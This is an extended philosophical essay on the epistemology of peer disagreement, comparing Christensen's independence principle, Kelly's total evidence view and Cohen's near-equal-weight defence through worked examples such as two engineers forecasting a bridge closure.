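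Your arithmetic is correct, and it rules out $45. But if you could conclude from it that your friend made the mistake, you would never have to take her disagreement seriously, even though she is right in half of these disputes. Under Christensen's principle, you may decide who made the mistake using only facts such as your track records and whether you are both sober. These don't favour either of you, so you should be about as confident in $45 as in $43. Christensen notes that even philosophers who usually defend sticking to one's own view tend to agree about this case.

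Applying the principle doesn't always make the two answers equally likely to be correct. Suppose you had done the sum on paper, checked it, and repeated it on a calculator in several ways, always getting $43. Your friend seems to have been just as careful, but she says $45. Most people would suspect that something odd had happened to her. Jennifer Lackey and Ernest Sosa have used cases like this to argue that you may rely on your own arithmetic.

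Christensen replies that you can keep your confidence without doing so. To use invented figures, suppose that people make a mistake in one of every 20 sums they do in their heads and one of every 100,000 they check this thoroughly, and that a friend gives a wrong answer as a joke at one dinner in 1,000. You know that you aren't joking. If you disagree after both working in your heads, the odds that the mistake is hers are about 51 to 50. If you disagree after both checking thoroughly, a joke is a hundred times more likely than a slip by her, and the odds are about 101 to 1. You could have worked this out before the bill arrived, so the argument doesn't depend on $43 being right.

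### Independent of whom?

When Nora applies Christensen's principle, she considers what Omar thinks and how reliable they both are, and leaves out her reading of the file. To form her independent impression, she relies on that reading and leaves out what Omar thinks.

| | In Nora's independent impression | In her assessment under Christensen's principle |
|---|---|---|
| How the corrosion figures bear on the bridge | counted | set aside |
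| Nora's fever when she read them | counted | counted |
| Omar's forecast of 0.1 | set aside | counted |
| Omar's record as a forecaster | set aside | counted |

So Nora forms her impression independently of Omar, but she has to set aside her own reasoning when she makes the assessment. She can still use the fact that she got 0.6, but she can't assume that 0.6 is a good reading of the file.

### Alicia and the drug

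In *Formulating Independence* (2019), Christensen uses a case without disagreement to show how such an assessment works. A source Alicia rightly trusts tells her that Karla has a May birthday if and only if Kayla doesn't, and that either Kayla has a May birthday or the twins Layla and Lola both do. Alicia correctly concludes, with a credence of 0.99, that Karla doesn't have a May birthday unless Layla does. If Karla has one, Kayla doesn't, so both twins must.

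Then she learns that someone slipped her a drug before she started. People on this drug feel clear-headed, but 30 per cent of their confident answers to this kind of problem are wrong. Alicia has taken it at parties and made mistakes at the same rate. She lowers her credence to about 0.7, which Christensen takes to be the rational response.

She could instead recheck the proof, note that it is valid, and infer that the drug hasn't affected her today. But the drug makes people feel sure of bad proofs too, so she would be relying on reasoning she has cause to doubt.

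Christensen calls the 0.7 Alicia's *independent hypothetical credence*. To find it, she ignores the support her two premises give her conclusion and treats her 0.99 like a reading from a measuring device. She asks how likely the conclusion is to be true, given that someone with her record became almost certain of it while on this drug.

A person's independent hypothetical credence can be higher than the credence they started with. Christensen describes a hiker who looks at the weather data and gives rain a probability of 0.5, then learns that her forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Her independent hypothetical credence in rain is above 0.5.

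It also isn't an ordinary conditional probability. Alicia's premises entail her conclusion, so the rules of probability require her to be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the two premises together. Yet she ends up almost certain of the premises and only 0.7 confident of the conclusion. Christensen accepts this consequence. He told Richard Marshall, in the interview *Disagreement*, that someone who lowers her confidence in a valid argument because a better logician rejects it violates one ideal of rationality, but would violate another by ignoring the logician.

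By Aird's definition, which excludes only other people's opinions, the 0.7 is now Alicia's own impression, because she has simply allowed for the drug.

### Why the evidence itself stays in

Suppose you know that your friend at the restaurant is bad at sums with 7s in them, and today's bill has three 7s. This is a good reason to trust your answer more than hers. You couldn't use it under a simpler principle that set aside the evidence, which here means the figures on the bill.

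On Christensen's principle, therefore, you can't use the arithmetic that leads from the figures to $43, but you can use the figures to judge who is more likely to have made a mistake. Omar's forecast similarly bears on both the bridge and Nora's reading of the file.

A medical example shows why the distinction matters. Freny is a doctor whose patient may have either of two diseases. A blood test rules out the first by a simple inference and the second by complicated statistics. Freny then learns that she has taken a drug that affects only complicated statistical thinking. She should remain confident that the patient doesn't have the first disease, but not that the patient doesn't have the second. Both conclusions rest on the same test result, so she can't get this answer by keeping some of the evidence and discarding the rest.

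She can get it by asking how often doctors in her condition are right when they rule out a disease by simple reasoning, and how often they are right when they use complicated statistics. She sets aside what the test shows directly about either disease but keeps the fact that she drew certain conclusions from it, and through those conclusions the test still affects her final credences. This also helps in large disputes, such as whether volcanoes or a meteor killed the dinosaurs, where nobody could list all the relevant evidence. The disputants can set aside the direct bearing of *all* their evidence on the question, and any part of it that they are good at judging will still count indirectly.

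Christensen's last formulation covers people who never had an initial credence. Omar would be one of them if Nora's number had been on the cover of his file. You start with the credence that would be rational given how the evidence bears directly on the question. You then ask how likely the claim is, given that someone relevantly like you had reached that credence from their evidence. Christensen says "someone like you" because, if you clearly remember never forming the credence, supposing that you did would imply that your memory is badly wrong.

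In this formulation, a person's actual impression is no longer the starting point. If Nora misread the units in a column and the file really supports 0.3, what she ought to believe depends on the 0.3, although she doesn't know this and will start from 0.6. Other people can use the formulation to criticise her final credence, but she can't follow it as a procedure unless her impression happens to be rational.

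### Nora's 0.6 as a reading

Suppose Nora's 0.6 is a rational reading of the file. Before she hears from Omar, she can ask how often bridges close when engineers like her give them a 0.6 chance of closing. If about 60 in 100 do, her independent hypothetical credence is also 0.6, and she has no reason to change her forecast.

Omar's 0.1 changes which past cases are relevant. Suppose the county has records of 100 bridges for which two equally good engineers read the same file, one arriving at 0.6 and the other at 0.1, and 35 of these bridges closed within ten years. Nora's independent hypothetical credence is then 0.35, and if her final credence should match it, she should hold 0.35 however good her reasoning was. Some of the engineers who said 0.6 in those cases also reasoned flawlessly, and the 35 already reflects their successes.

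This 0.35 doesn't come from splitting the difference between 0.6 and 0.1, because she should hold 0.2 if 20 of the 100 bridges had closed. The right credence can also lie outside the range of the two forecasts. Christensen describes someone who would be more than 0.92 confident in a claim but settles on 0.92 to allow for his own mistakes. He then finds that a peer who went through much the same process has reached 0.91. Her answer is a sign that he hasn't made a mistake, so he should move above 0.92.

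The kind of reasoning Nora used can affect the answer. Suppose engineers who rely on measured corrosion are right more often than those who rely on photographs. If Nora relied on measurements and Omar on photographs, she should look only at past disputes in which the engineers differed in the same way, and perhaps 50 in 100 of those bridges closed. She may use the fact that she relied on measurements, but not her conclusion that they show the bridge is in danger.

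Nora also has to avoid correcting for the same thing twice. If she has already lowered her impression to 0.6 because of her fever, the relevant cases are those in which engineers with a fever had made a similar correction. She shouldn't treat the fact that she got 0.6 as a further reason to think that the bridge will close. Christensen points out that if you work out a sum and then reflect that you got 43, this gives you no extra confidence in 43, while learning that a reliable friend got 43 does. The reading replaces Nora's reasoning during the assessment, so she doesn't count the file twice.

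### Do you ever need the disputed belief?

Andrew Moon's *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers a series of counterexamples to the 2011 principle and proposes a revised version. In Christensen's adaptation of one of Moon's examples, Boris knows that Cho is a reliable source. Cho tells him that Peggy is at a party, and that if Peggy is there, Quinn is unreliable about where Peggy is. Boris then meets Quinn, whom he otherwise knows nothing about, and Quinn says that Peggy isn't at the party. Boris dismisses this, which seems reasonable, but he apparently does so by assuming that Peggy *is* at the party, which is what Quinn denies.

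Christensen replies that Boris does not need this assumption. A source he knew to be reliable made a claim and warned him that a stranger would be unreliable if the claim was true. The stranger then denied the claim. People who believe a claim in circumstances like these are usually right, and Boris can recognise this without knowing who Peggy is or where she has gone.

Moon prefers to add exceptions to the principle. As Christensen describes one of them, you may use your disputed reasoning to criticise the other person's belief if the criticism doesn't entail that the belief is false. Christensen thinks this allows too much. Suppose two equally good forecasters have the same weather data, and each very occasionally becomes overconfident or underconfident. One predicts rain, hears that the other doesn't, and concludes that since the data make rain very likely, her colleague must have misread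 them. Her criticism doesn't entail that it will rain, so the exception would permit it. But she has dismissed her colleague just as unfairly as if she had argued that her colleague is wrong because it will rain.

Both principles give the right verdict on Boris's case, so it doesn't decide between them. Christensen's principle handles the forecasters' case better. He concedes that Boris would naturally explain himself by saying that Peggy is at the party, but people often explain a belief without mentioning what makes it reasonable.

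### Evidence the other person lacks

Errol Lord puts more weight on natural explanations in *From Independence to Conciliationism* (2013). In his example, you live at 10 Maple Street, where letters keep arriving for Adams, who has moved out without telling the post office. Priscilla, who sorts the mail, believes that Adams still lives there. You may obviously ignore her opinion. Lord thinks you may do so *because* you know that only you and your roommate live in the flat, and your roommate isn't Adams. But this was your original reasoning, so Christensen's principle wouldn't let you use it to dismiss her opinion.

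Christensen could point out that you have been inside the flat and Priscilla hasn't, which is a fact about your evidence that you may use. Lord grants that this gives the right verdict, but he thinks it would be bizarre if you could say that you have more evidence than Priscilla but not what the evidence is. He imagines a referee who stays silent when you say the first and blows a whistle when you say the second.

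Lord then considers weaker versions of the rule. If it applied only to people with the same evidence, it would still prevent a philosophy lecturer from marking a student's answer wrong because of what the set passage means. If it applied only to equals, it would no longer explain why the student shouldn't dismiss the lecturer, and Lord thinks this version would still be false. Suppose your roommate Mark, who has seen everything you have and is normally as sensible as you, believes that Adams lives with you. Lord says that you may dismiss this on your original evidence, even if you find out that Mark is sober and in his right mind.

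He concludes that conciliationism can't be derived from an independence principle, though he allows that it may be true on other grounds. Christensen never derived it from independence alone. In 2011 he said that the principle by itself requires no change of belief, because it concerns only how to assess the other person. He had to add a second principle, about what to do with that assessment, to get conciliationism.

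Christensen (2018), in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, replies to Lord by changing what the other person knows. Your colleague Wendy is a meteorologist who has the same data as you and an equally good record. If you predict rain and she doesn't, you can't dismiss her by pointing to the data, even if you have read it correctly. If the evidence alone were enough to dismiss Priscilla, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be enough to dismiss Wendy. You can dismiss Priscilla because you know more than she does, but you don't know more than Wendy. Once you have dismissed Priscilla for that reason, you can tell her who lives in the flat and explain where she went wrong.

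That handles the whistle case, because it lets you cite your evidence after you have decided how seriously to take Priscilla. Mark's case is harder. Most people would share Lord's reaction to him, but they are probably imagining that Mark is joking or confused, whatever he says. If you had somehow had many such disputes with Mark and he had been right in about half of them, you should start to doubt your own view of who is in the spare room.

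### Working it out again

In 2011 Christensen referred to "the reasoning behind" a belief, which could mean one particular piece of reasoning or any reasoning from the same evidence to the same conclusion. Han van Wietmarschen argues that only the first, narrower version of the principle is well motivated. On his view, Omar's answer suggests that Nora made a mistake when she read the file, not that she is bad at reading files. If she reasoned correctly, the file still justifies a forecast of 0.6, but he thinks she couldn't rationally keep that forecast on the basis of her own reading.

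The narrow version seems to allow Nora to reread the file, get 0.6 again, and rely on the second reading. Christensen answers with the example of a pilot flying so high that she may be short of oxygen, which impairs judgment without making people feel impaired. She knows this before she looks at the fuel gauge, when she has not yet done any reasoning about her fuel that she could set aside. She still has reason to distrust any calculation she makes at that altitude, including a second one.

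Christensen says, though, that when you recheck a sum and get the same answer, you learn something new about your reliability, since people who get the same answer twice are more likely to be right. How much you learn depends on the sort of mistake you might have made. Suppose you and your friend disagree over the bill, and $43 and $45 now seem equally likely. If $43 is right, you have a 90 per cent chance of getting it again when you redo the sum. If your first $43 came from a random slip, your chance of making the same slip again might be 1 per cent. Getting $43 again would then make the odds 90 to 1 that it is right. But if the mistake you might have made was misremembering the size of the tip, you would probably get $43 again whether or not it was right, so a second attempt would tell you almost nothing.

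Your friend can recheck too, and if she gets $45 again, the odds return to even. Nora's second reading of the file is less useful than a second attempt at a sum, because if she overrates rust the first time, she will probably overrate it again.

### When there is no record to consult

Nora's case is unusually easy because the county's archive records who was right. Many disputes have no such record, and people may also disagree about how to tell who was right. Christensen imagines a man in a tinfoil hat who says that most people are deluded and that Elvis told him so. You can't appeal to your own sanity, because he disputes that too. Once you set aside everything he disputes, you have almost nothing left to assess either of you by.

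How you should then change your mind depends on the second principle. On one version, you must move towards the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think you are more likely to be right. The man in the hat could then talk you out of nearly everything. Christensen prefers to say that you must move only as far as you have good independent reason to think the other person is as well informed as you are and as likely to have reasoned correctly. Nora has strong reason to think this of Omar, but you have no such reason in the case of the man in the hat.

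Christensen later based this on a default entitlement to trust one's own thinking. He doubts that any adult has no evidence about their own reliability, but thinks someone with none would still be rational to have some confidence in their beliefs, since nobody can base beliefs on a source they can't trust at all. This resembles Wedgwood's fundamental trust in one's own intuitions. But on Christensen's account, the entitlement counts for less as one gains more independent evidence about the people who disagree.

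Christensen's independence principle has the awkward consequence that the less you know about the people who disagree with you, the more of your own view you may keep. You may therefore rely most on your impressions about the questions where they are hardest to check. The man in the hat is also entitled by default to keep his own view. Christensen can criticise him only for how he formed his beliefs, because he responds to your disagreement by the same rule you follow.

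On Christensen's view, disagreeing about many claims can sometimes justify more confidence than disagreeing about one. Suppose you meet a stranger at a meteorology seminar and disagree with him about one claim. You should lose some confidence, because he is probably about as good at this as you are. If you then disagree about two dozen unrelated claims, it becomes very unlikely that you are both competent. Christensen thinks that if you have better grounds for ruling out your own incompetence than his, you may return to most of your original confidence, including on the first claim, without assuming that you were right about any of them.

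Judging yourself from outside is harder when whatever distorts your opinion also distorts your assessment of yourself. Christensen gives the example of Isaac, who believes that his president is a habitual liar and feels sick whenever he hears the man's voice. Isaac knows that his loathing may have affected his opinion. It may also affect his judgment of how far to trust that opinion and how reliable the president's supporters are. It seems that he should be less confident than his own assessment would support, but Christensen doesn't know how to work out by how much, or whether Isaac's doubts about his doubts would ever end.

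### Must the final credence match?

Christensen hasn't always committed to the same answer. In 2011 he said that a person should move towards a dissenter's view to the extent that she has strong independent reasons to think him sincere, well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly. If these reasons strongly favour treating him as an equal, and the two hold sharply opposed views, she should stop being much more confident in her own view than in his. He said he was far from having a formula.

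In *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, Christensen (2016) examined a stricter proposal, which he called the Simple Thermometer Model. Under this model, a person's final credence should equal her independent hypothetical credence, so Alicia's should be 0.7 and Nora's 0.35. He noted that the model captures why people shouldn't rely on the reasoning in dispute but faces intuitive difficulties.

In 2019 Christensen used looser wording, writing that the final credence should *reflect* the independent hypothetical one. A footnote explains that on the view he favours, the two would match. He used "reflect" so that people who think evidence about one's own reliability deserves less weight could accept the rest of the account. He later told Marshall that he still had no formulation of the principle he was happy with.

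Christensen's own confidence in conciliationism illustrates how hard matching is in practice. Many excellent epistemologists reject the view, and he says he is significantly less sure of it than he would be if they all accepted it, but he suspects that he is still a bit more confident than it allows.

Under the looser wording, Nora must take her 0.35 into account but needn't end up there. She might settle on 0.45 if the condition of the girders also counts directly towards what she should believe. So someone who thinks matching throws away the original evidence can reject matching and still accept the independence principle. They would agree with Christensen that Nora may not use her reading of the file to decide how reliable Omar is, but disagree with him about whether she may use it again afterwards.

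## What does Kelly's total evidence view do with one's own impression?

When Nora assesses Omar by Christensen's rule, she uses the fact that she got 0.6 but not the reasoning that led her to it. On Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, presented in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), what Nora should believe after the two compare estimates depends on the file as well as on the facts that she got 0.6 and Omar got 0.1.

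Kelly developed the total evidence view as an alternative to the equal weight view, which is a form of conciliationism. Conciliationists hold that a peer's disagreement should move you towards the peer, and the equal weight view adds that you should give the peer's opinion the same weight as your own. With credences, this usually means averaging the two. If an agnostic gives God's existence a probability of 0.5 and an atheist who is her peer gives it 0.1, then on the equal weight view both should move to 0.3. Likewise, Nora and Omar should both move to 0.35.

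### A horse race and two thermometers

Two people with equally good eyesight stand side by side at the finish of a very close race. To one it looks as though Horse A won, and to the other, Horse B. Once they have spoken, neither should be confident of what he saw. Similarly, suppose your thermometer reads 68 degrees and your friend's, which has been equally accurate in the past, reads 72. It would be unreasonable to go on believing that it is 68 degrees just because that is the reading on your own thermometer. These verdicts seem obvious, and they can make the equal weight view seem obvious too.

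Kelly accepts both verdicts but points out that his view also implies them. The two spectators start with different evidence, since each knows only how the finish looked to him. When they talk, they pool this evidence, and together it favours neither horse. The owners of the thermometers likewise each gain a second reading. But Nora and Omar already had the same file, so when they compare estimates, neither learns of a new crack or a new load test. So examples in which people pool different evidence can't show that evidence people already share stops counting.

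### Could both of them be reasonable?

Suppose two people have the same evidence for a hypothesis. One gives it 0.7 and the other slightly less. Both credences are perfectly reasonable, and each knew before they met that a credence like the other's would be reasonable too. On the equal weight view, both should change their credences. Kelly asks why they should, when neither has learned anything that counts against her own credence.

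A defender of equal weight could reply that the case is impossible. According to the uniqueness thesis, any body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a claim rational, so at least one of the two must be slightly unreasonable. Kelly considers this an extremely strong claim. Even Bayesians who think rationality tightly limits people's starting probabilities rarely think it permits only one set of them. Kelly believes the thesis is false but grants it for the sake of argument, because he thinks the equal weight view fails even if the thesis is true.

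Stewart Cohen (2013), in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, argues that equal weight needs only a weaker claim than the uniqueness thesis, namely that nobody can rationally hold one credence while believing that a different one is also rational on her evidence. His reason is that two different credences can be equally rational but not equally accurate, because a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. Since you have no reason to think that your credence is more accurate than your peer's, you should expect to be more accurate if you move towards theirs.

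Cohen adds that you don't need to meet the peer, because it is enough to recognise that another credence would be rational. If Nora thought that any figure from 0.5 to 0.7 was a reasonable reading of the file, this would presumably push her towards the middle of the range. So for someone who knows which credences are reasonable, his weaker claim comes close to giving a single right answer after all.

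### When opinions replace the evidence

Assuming uniqueness, Kelly describes two peers with the same substantial evidence. One has a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis and the other has 0.2, which is what the evidence supports. Before they meet, only the person at 0.8 has any reason to change her mind. On the equal weight view, both should move by 0.3 after they meet and end at 0.5. Kelly agrees that the person at 0.8 should come down a long way, and even that the person at 0.2 should probably go up a little. But he finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them misjudged the evidence.

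His deeper complaint is that the answer would be 0.5 whatever the evidence was. An outsider who knew only the two opinions could reasonably settle on 0.5, but the peers know much more. Kelly compares this with finding that two of your own beliefs conflict. You don't automatically drop both, because one may have good evidence and the other none.

The equal weight view also seems to make reasonable beliefs too easy to get. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in a hypothesis, but two peers misjudge it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They settle on 0.8. When they ask each other for reasons, both cite the same evidence, which counts against the hypothesis. If the equal weight view is right, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them, and being any less confident would be unreasonable.

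Kelly thinks the same problem arises for someone who hasn't met a peer. If averaging two opinions settles what two peers should believe, then "averaging" one opinion should settle what one person should believe. Someone who arrives at 0.7 should then hold 0.7, and if she had arrived at 0.6 or 0.8, she should have held that instead. Simply having the impression would make it reasonable. Christensen can resist this step, because he thinks reflecting on your own answer gives you no extra confidence in it.

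Kelly also asks why opinions should displace other evidence at all. He imagines a forecaster who builds a machine to predict rain. When the machine enters a certain state, it rains the next day 70 per cent of the time, and she and her peers are about as reliable as the machine. She will ignore the machine if enough of her other data point the other way. It would be odd if the same data could not outweigh a colleague's prediction, which is related to tomorrow's weather in much the same way.

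According to Cohen, Christensen defends equal weight as a view only about how to respond to disagreement. On this reading, peers who split the difference have responded correctly, but their beliefs may still be irrational because of earlier mistakes. Kelly had considered a similar reading and found a different problem with it. The peers who began at 0.8 and 0.2 would both end at 0.5 with exactly the same evidence, yet one would be reasonable and the other not.

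### How much a peer's opinion counts

This doesn't show that Nora may ignore Omar. In another of Kelly's examples, a mathematician proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, she sees that it is, and she is almost certain of the result. She then shows it to several respected colleagues in turn, and each independently judges it unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to stay almost certain. But if she could give the first colleague's verdict no weight, she would be just as confident when she consulted the second, and she could dismiss every later verdict in the same way.

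The colleagues' verdicts are misleading, but they are still evidence that she has made a mistake. Kelly compares her to someone who chooses between two job offers while drunk. Being drunk isn't a reason for or against either job, but this person knows that drunk people often make mistakes in weighing reasons. They should therefore be less sure of their choice than if they were sober, even if they weighed the reasons perfectly.

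In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly argued that once you have examined the evidence thoroughly, a peer's disagreement does not in itself tend to make it irrational to keep your belief. By 2010 he had changed his mind and held that such disagreement usually gives you a reason to be less confident.

Kelly gives no formula for combining the evidence with people's opinions of it. He thinks there is no general answer to which counts for more, and offers cases at both extremes. In one, a variant of the restaurant dispute, you correctly get $43 and your friend gets $450, which is more than the whole bill. What you know about the bill then far outweighs your friend's opinion, however good your friend's record is. Some philosophers have since tried to be more exact. *A Higher-Order Approach to Disagreement* (2017) offers a simple formal framework because, according to the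 article, earlier work on disagreement as higher-order evidence had not produced precise ones.

On Kelly's view, opinions overwhelm the evidence when there are enough of them. If infinitely many peers examined a finite body of evidence and divided evenly, they should all suspend judgment, whatever the evidence supports. If a large number of usually reliable people independently committed the same fallacy, it would typically become reasonable for them to believe its conclusion once they learned that they agreed. So Kelly accepts that people can make a belief reasonable by agreeing with each other, but he objects to two people being able to do it so easily.

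Independence matters a great deal here. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly everyone of his generation who had studied at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of their meaning, and synthetic ones. Most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. If a student believes something because her teacher does, her belief adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

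Kelly argues that when peers divide evenly, their opinions do not cancel out and leave everyone with whatever the evidence supports, because a larger share of the total evidence now favours agnosticism. If the peers' credences are 0.8 and 0.2 and the evidence strongly supports the hypothesis, he thinks the reasonable credence is above 0.5 but below what the evidence alone supports. His argument about shares is doubtful, because in the odds arithmetic ratios of 3 and 1/3 multiply to 1 and leave the odds unchanged, however small the original evidence was. The comparison with the drunk person supports his conclusion better. Omar's answer is a sign that Nora may have misread the file, so it weakens the support she can draw from it.

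### Two sides of an impression

If Kelly is right, Nora's impression matters in two ways. It is a response to the file, which is still evidence about the bridge. The fact that she has this impression is also evidence, as Omar's 0.1 is, because she is an engineer with a good record.

If the file supports 0.6, Omar has misjudged it, and Nora should lower her credence from 0.6 because of his answer but stay above 0.35. If the file supports 0.1, Nora has misjudged it and should end below 0.35. Kelly gives no weights, but suppose that the file counts as much as the two opinions together, and that the opinions alone point to 0.35. Nora's credence should then be 0.475 in the first case and 0.225 in the second. Omar should reach the same credence as Nora, because they now have the same evidence.

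So the same impression, from the same engineer with the same record, can deserve more or less trust, depending on whether it was a correct response to the file. Kelly rejects the idea that people may give their opinions extra weight just because they are their own. If Nora has misread the file, she should end up closer to Omar's original number than to her own.

How compelling the impression feels to her makes no difference either. Good and bad reasoning can feel exactly the same to the person doing it, and Kelly sees no reason to conclude that their results are equally justified. He disagrees here with Huemer about fallacies that seem sound to the person who commits them.

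A person can also keep an impression after losing the evidence behind it. In another of Kelly's cases, someone reads out ten three-digit numbers while you and a peer add them in your heads, keeping only a running total. You get 5,863 and your peer gets 5,883. Neither of you remembers the numbers, so all you have to go on is that two people who are equally good at adding got different totals, and you should split the difference. Similarly, if the county lost the file and Nora had forgotten what was in it, she would have only her 0.6 and Omar's 0.1, and she should probably hold 0.35. If the file then turned up, she might have to change her credence again, although neither engineer's original opinion had changed.

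### Does this count the file twice?

Nora got her 0.6 from the file, so if she counts both as evidence, she seems to count the file twice. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, asks how many pieces of evidence a rational person has once she has made a judgment from some evidence and knows that she has. Counting two looks like double counting, but counting one seems to mean ignoring either her original evidence or the fact that someone rational has made this judgment, which anyone else would treat as evidence.

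Kelly thinks that screening off could remove the conflict. One fact screens off another if the second is normally evidence but adds nothing once you know the first. Detectives look for a suspect's fingerprints because they show that she was at the scene. If they already know that she was there when the crime took place, finding her prints adds nothing to the case against her.

Either evidence or judgment could screen the other in this way. If judgments screen evidence, then once Nora takes her 0.6 into account, the file, like the fingerprints, adds nothing. She is left with one engineer's 0.6 and another's 0.1, which leads naturally to the equal weight view. Weatherson argues that the philosopher Adam Elga's version of that view depends on the principle that judgments screen evidence, which he thinks is false. If evidence screens judgments, then Nora learns nothing from her 0.6 that she hasn't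 already learned from the file, though her 0.6 is still useful to a county official who hasn't read the file.

Kelly seems to count one's own impression as evidence. When two peers disagree, he lists both their opinions as further pieces of evidence, roughly equal in strength and pointing in opposite directions. This would be double counting if Nora first concluded from the corrosion readings that closure had a probability of 0.6, and then became more confident because she, a good engineer, had reached that conclusion.

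Nora needn't count the file twice, because the file and the opinions can bear on different questions. The corrosion readings are evidence about the bridge, and the opinions are evidence about what the readings show. If Nora could read files infallibly, she would learn nothing from either her number or Omar's, because the opinions add no evidence about whether the bridge will close beyond what is in the file. Since she is fallible, she should be unsure what the file supports, and it helps her to know what another good engineer made of it. Her own 0.6 is already her answer to that question, so only Omar's number gives her new information. But this reading of the total evidence view means giving up Kelly's suggestion that her own opinion is a separate item to set against Omar's.

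### Nora can't tell which case she is in

If Nora knew what the file supported, she wouldn't need advice about Omar. The county's records include 100 bridges for which two equally good engineers arrived at 0.6 and 0.1, and 35 of those bridges closed. Suppose the file supported 0.6 for 50 of them, of which 30 closed, and 0.1 for the other 50, of which 5 closed. Kelly can then say that 0.35 suits someone who knows only the two forecasts, but that it is too low for the first 50 bridges and too high for the other 50.

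But an engineer who says 0.6 thinks the file supports 0.6, whichever kind of file it is. If all 100 of these engineers heard about Kelly's view, decided they had read their files correctly and settled on 0.475, together they would expect 47 or 48 closures, but there would be only 35.

Kelly considers this objection using an analogy with thermometers. If you can't tell whether your thermometer or your friend's is broken, you shouldn't favour yours, even if it is the one that works. His first answer is that peers can examine each other's reasoning. When Omar explains how he got 0.1 and his reasons turn out to be poor, Nora has in a sense watched his thermometer malfunction. But the critic can say that Nora still can't tell a malfunction from a correct reading, because she is using the judgment that Omar disputes.

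Kelly challenges the assumption that the two peers are equally well placed to judge their own readings of the evidence. When someone responds correctly to evidence, it is usually because she recognises that the evidence supports her belief, and people can't recognise that something is so without having some justification for thinking it is so. Someone who misjudges the evidence can't have recognised that it supports her view, because it doesn't. Kelly argues that to keep the two sides level, a defender of equal weight must claim that a person who recognises what the evidence supports has no more justification for her opinion of it than if she had got it wrong. He finds that claim dubious and says nobody has argued for it.

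Kelly argues, using a point he owes to Nick Beckstead, that Nora doesn't need an independent sign, such as a good record, that she has read the file correctly. You can surely see that all your evidence, taken together, supports the belief that the sun is larger than the moon. You can't be relying on further evidence that it does, because the total already includes all the evidence you have. So people can sometimes see what their evidence supports just by appreciating the evidence. Doubts about how you judged the evidence can lower your confidence in your conclusion, but good evidence can also raise your justified confidence that you have judged it well.

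Elga argues that any such asymmetry leads to absurd results. Suppose you and a friend with an equal record judge a long series of claims, and each time you disagree, you are 70 per cent confident that the mistake is your friend's. After enough disagreements, you will be very confident that you are the better judge, without ever having checked an answer. Kelly agrees that this is absurd, but his view has no rule that lets you favour yourself by 70 per cent or any other amount, and it implies that you should sometimes think the mistake is probably yours.

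Kelly accepts that you can come to think less of a peer because of disputes alone. In his example, another member of your seminar strikes you as sensible at the first meeting. Over the term you disagree often, and his arguments seem flimsy and his replies weak. By the end you no longer regard him as your peer. Kelly says this may be reasonable if the arguments really were flimsy, but not if you were too dogmatic to see their merits. He thinks this difference affects whether your conclusion is reasonable, even though it may be very hard to tell which is true.

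This is a defensible account of what makes a credence reasonable, but it gives Nora no way to work out hers. She can only look at the file again, preferably with Omar, and how much she should then change her credence depends on how often such reviews reach the right answer. Suppose that engineers who review a disputed file together correctly identify whether it supports 0.6 or 0.1 in 80 per cent of cases. They will then decide that 50 of the 100 files support 0.6, and be right about 40 of them. Of the bridges in these 50 files, 24 of those 40 and 1 of the other 10 will close, which is 25 in all, so Nora's credence should be 0.5 if she and Omar decide that the file supports 0.6. If they decide that it supports 0.1, her credence should be 0.2. If such reviews do no better than chance, it should stay at 0.35.

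Christensen could accept all of this, since it relies only on how often such meetings succeed. Kelly goes further. He thinks that if Nora has read the file correctly, she is entitled to more than 0.35 before any such meeting. That is hard to defend for a forecast, but more convincing for the mathematician, who can go through her proof line by line and show why each line follows.

### Cohen's defence of nearly equal weight

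Each side in this dispute can accuse the other of ignoring something. *More Hope for Conciliationism* presents this as a general puzzle about higher-order evidence. The puzzle also arises when people learn that they share a bias or have taken a drug that distorts reasoning. If they change their minds, they seem to ignore their original evidence, and if they don't, they seem to ignore the warning. Cohen tries to show that people who give equal weight to a peer's opinion don't ignore anything.

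He grants that if Nora is right about the file, she may have more justification for her reading than Omar has for his. But she also needs a reason to think that her reading is better than Omar's. Cohen points out that you could have better grounds for trusting your thermometer than I have for trusting mine, and still have no idea how well mine works.

Cohen also doubts that Nora keeps her advantage after the conversation. Kelly says that she is better placed because she recognises what the file supports, and that recognition plausibly involves knowledge. Cohen says that after hearing from Omar, she no longer knows that her credence is the right one. If she did, it would be hard to explain why she couldn't just ignore him. She may still feel surer of her reading than of his, but he may be just as sure of his own, and the same applies if they compare how sure they are entitled to be.

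Cohen's main argument starts from the premise that how far Nora should move depends only on what her evidence supports. Her evidence doesn't show whether Omar's credence is reasonable. If both credences were reasonable, she should split the difference, for the reasons to do with accuracy. So if she should move less when Omar is unreasonable, how far she should move would depend on something her evidence doesn't show.

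Kelly has two possible replies. He can argue that Nora's evidence does bear on Omar's judgment, since he thinks a person who appreciates the file can see that it doesn't support 0.1. Cohen objects that you don't in general learn what evidence supports from the evidence itself. For example, you can judge that something's looking red is evidence that it is red without looking at anything. But this seems to concede that Nora can learn what a file supports by thinking, which is most of what Kelly needs. Kelly can also reject the claim that two reasonable peers should split the difference. Cohen presumes that he would accept it, but Kelly says he is inclined to think that, in some cases, both may reasonably keep their original credences.

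Cohen firmly defends equal weight only for people whose original credence was rational. Suppose the file supports 0.1, so Omar is right and Nora is wrong. Omar should move to 0.35, because he can't tell that Nora's opinion is misleading evidence. But everything Nora has, apart from her own mistake, supports 0.1, including Omar's opinion. So it seems that she should move all the way to 0.1, although she isn't in a position to know this. If both respond rationally, Nora ends up with the credence the file supports even though she misread it, and Omar, who read it correctly, doesn't. Cohen admits that this may seem odd, but thinks it happens because Omar is the one who received misleading evidence.

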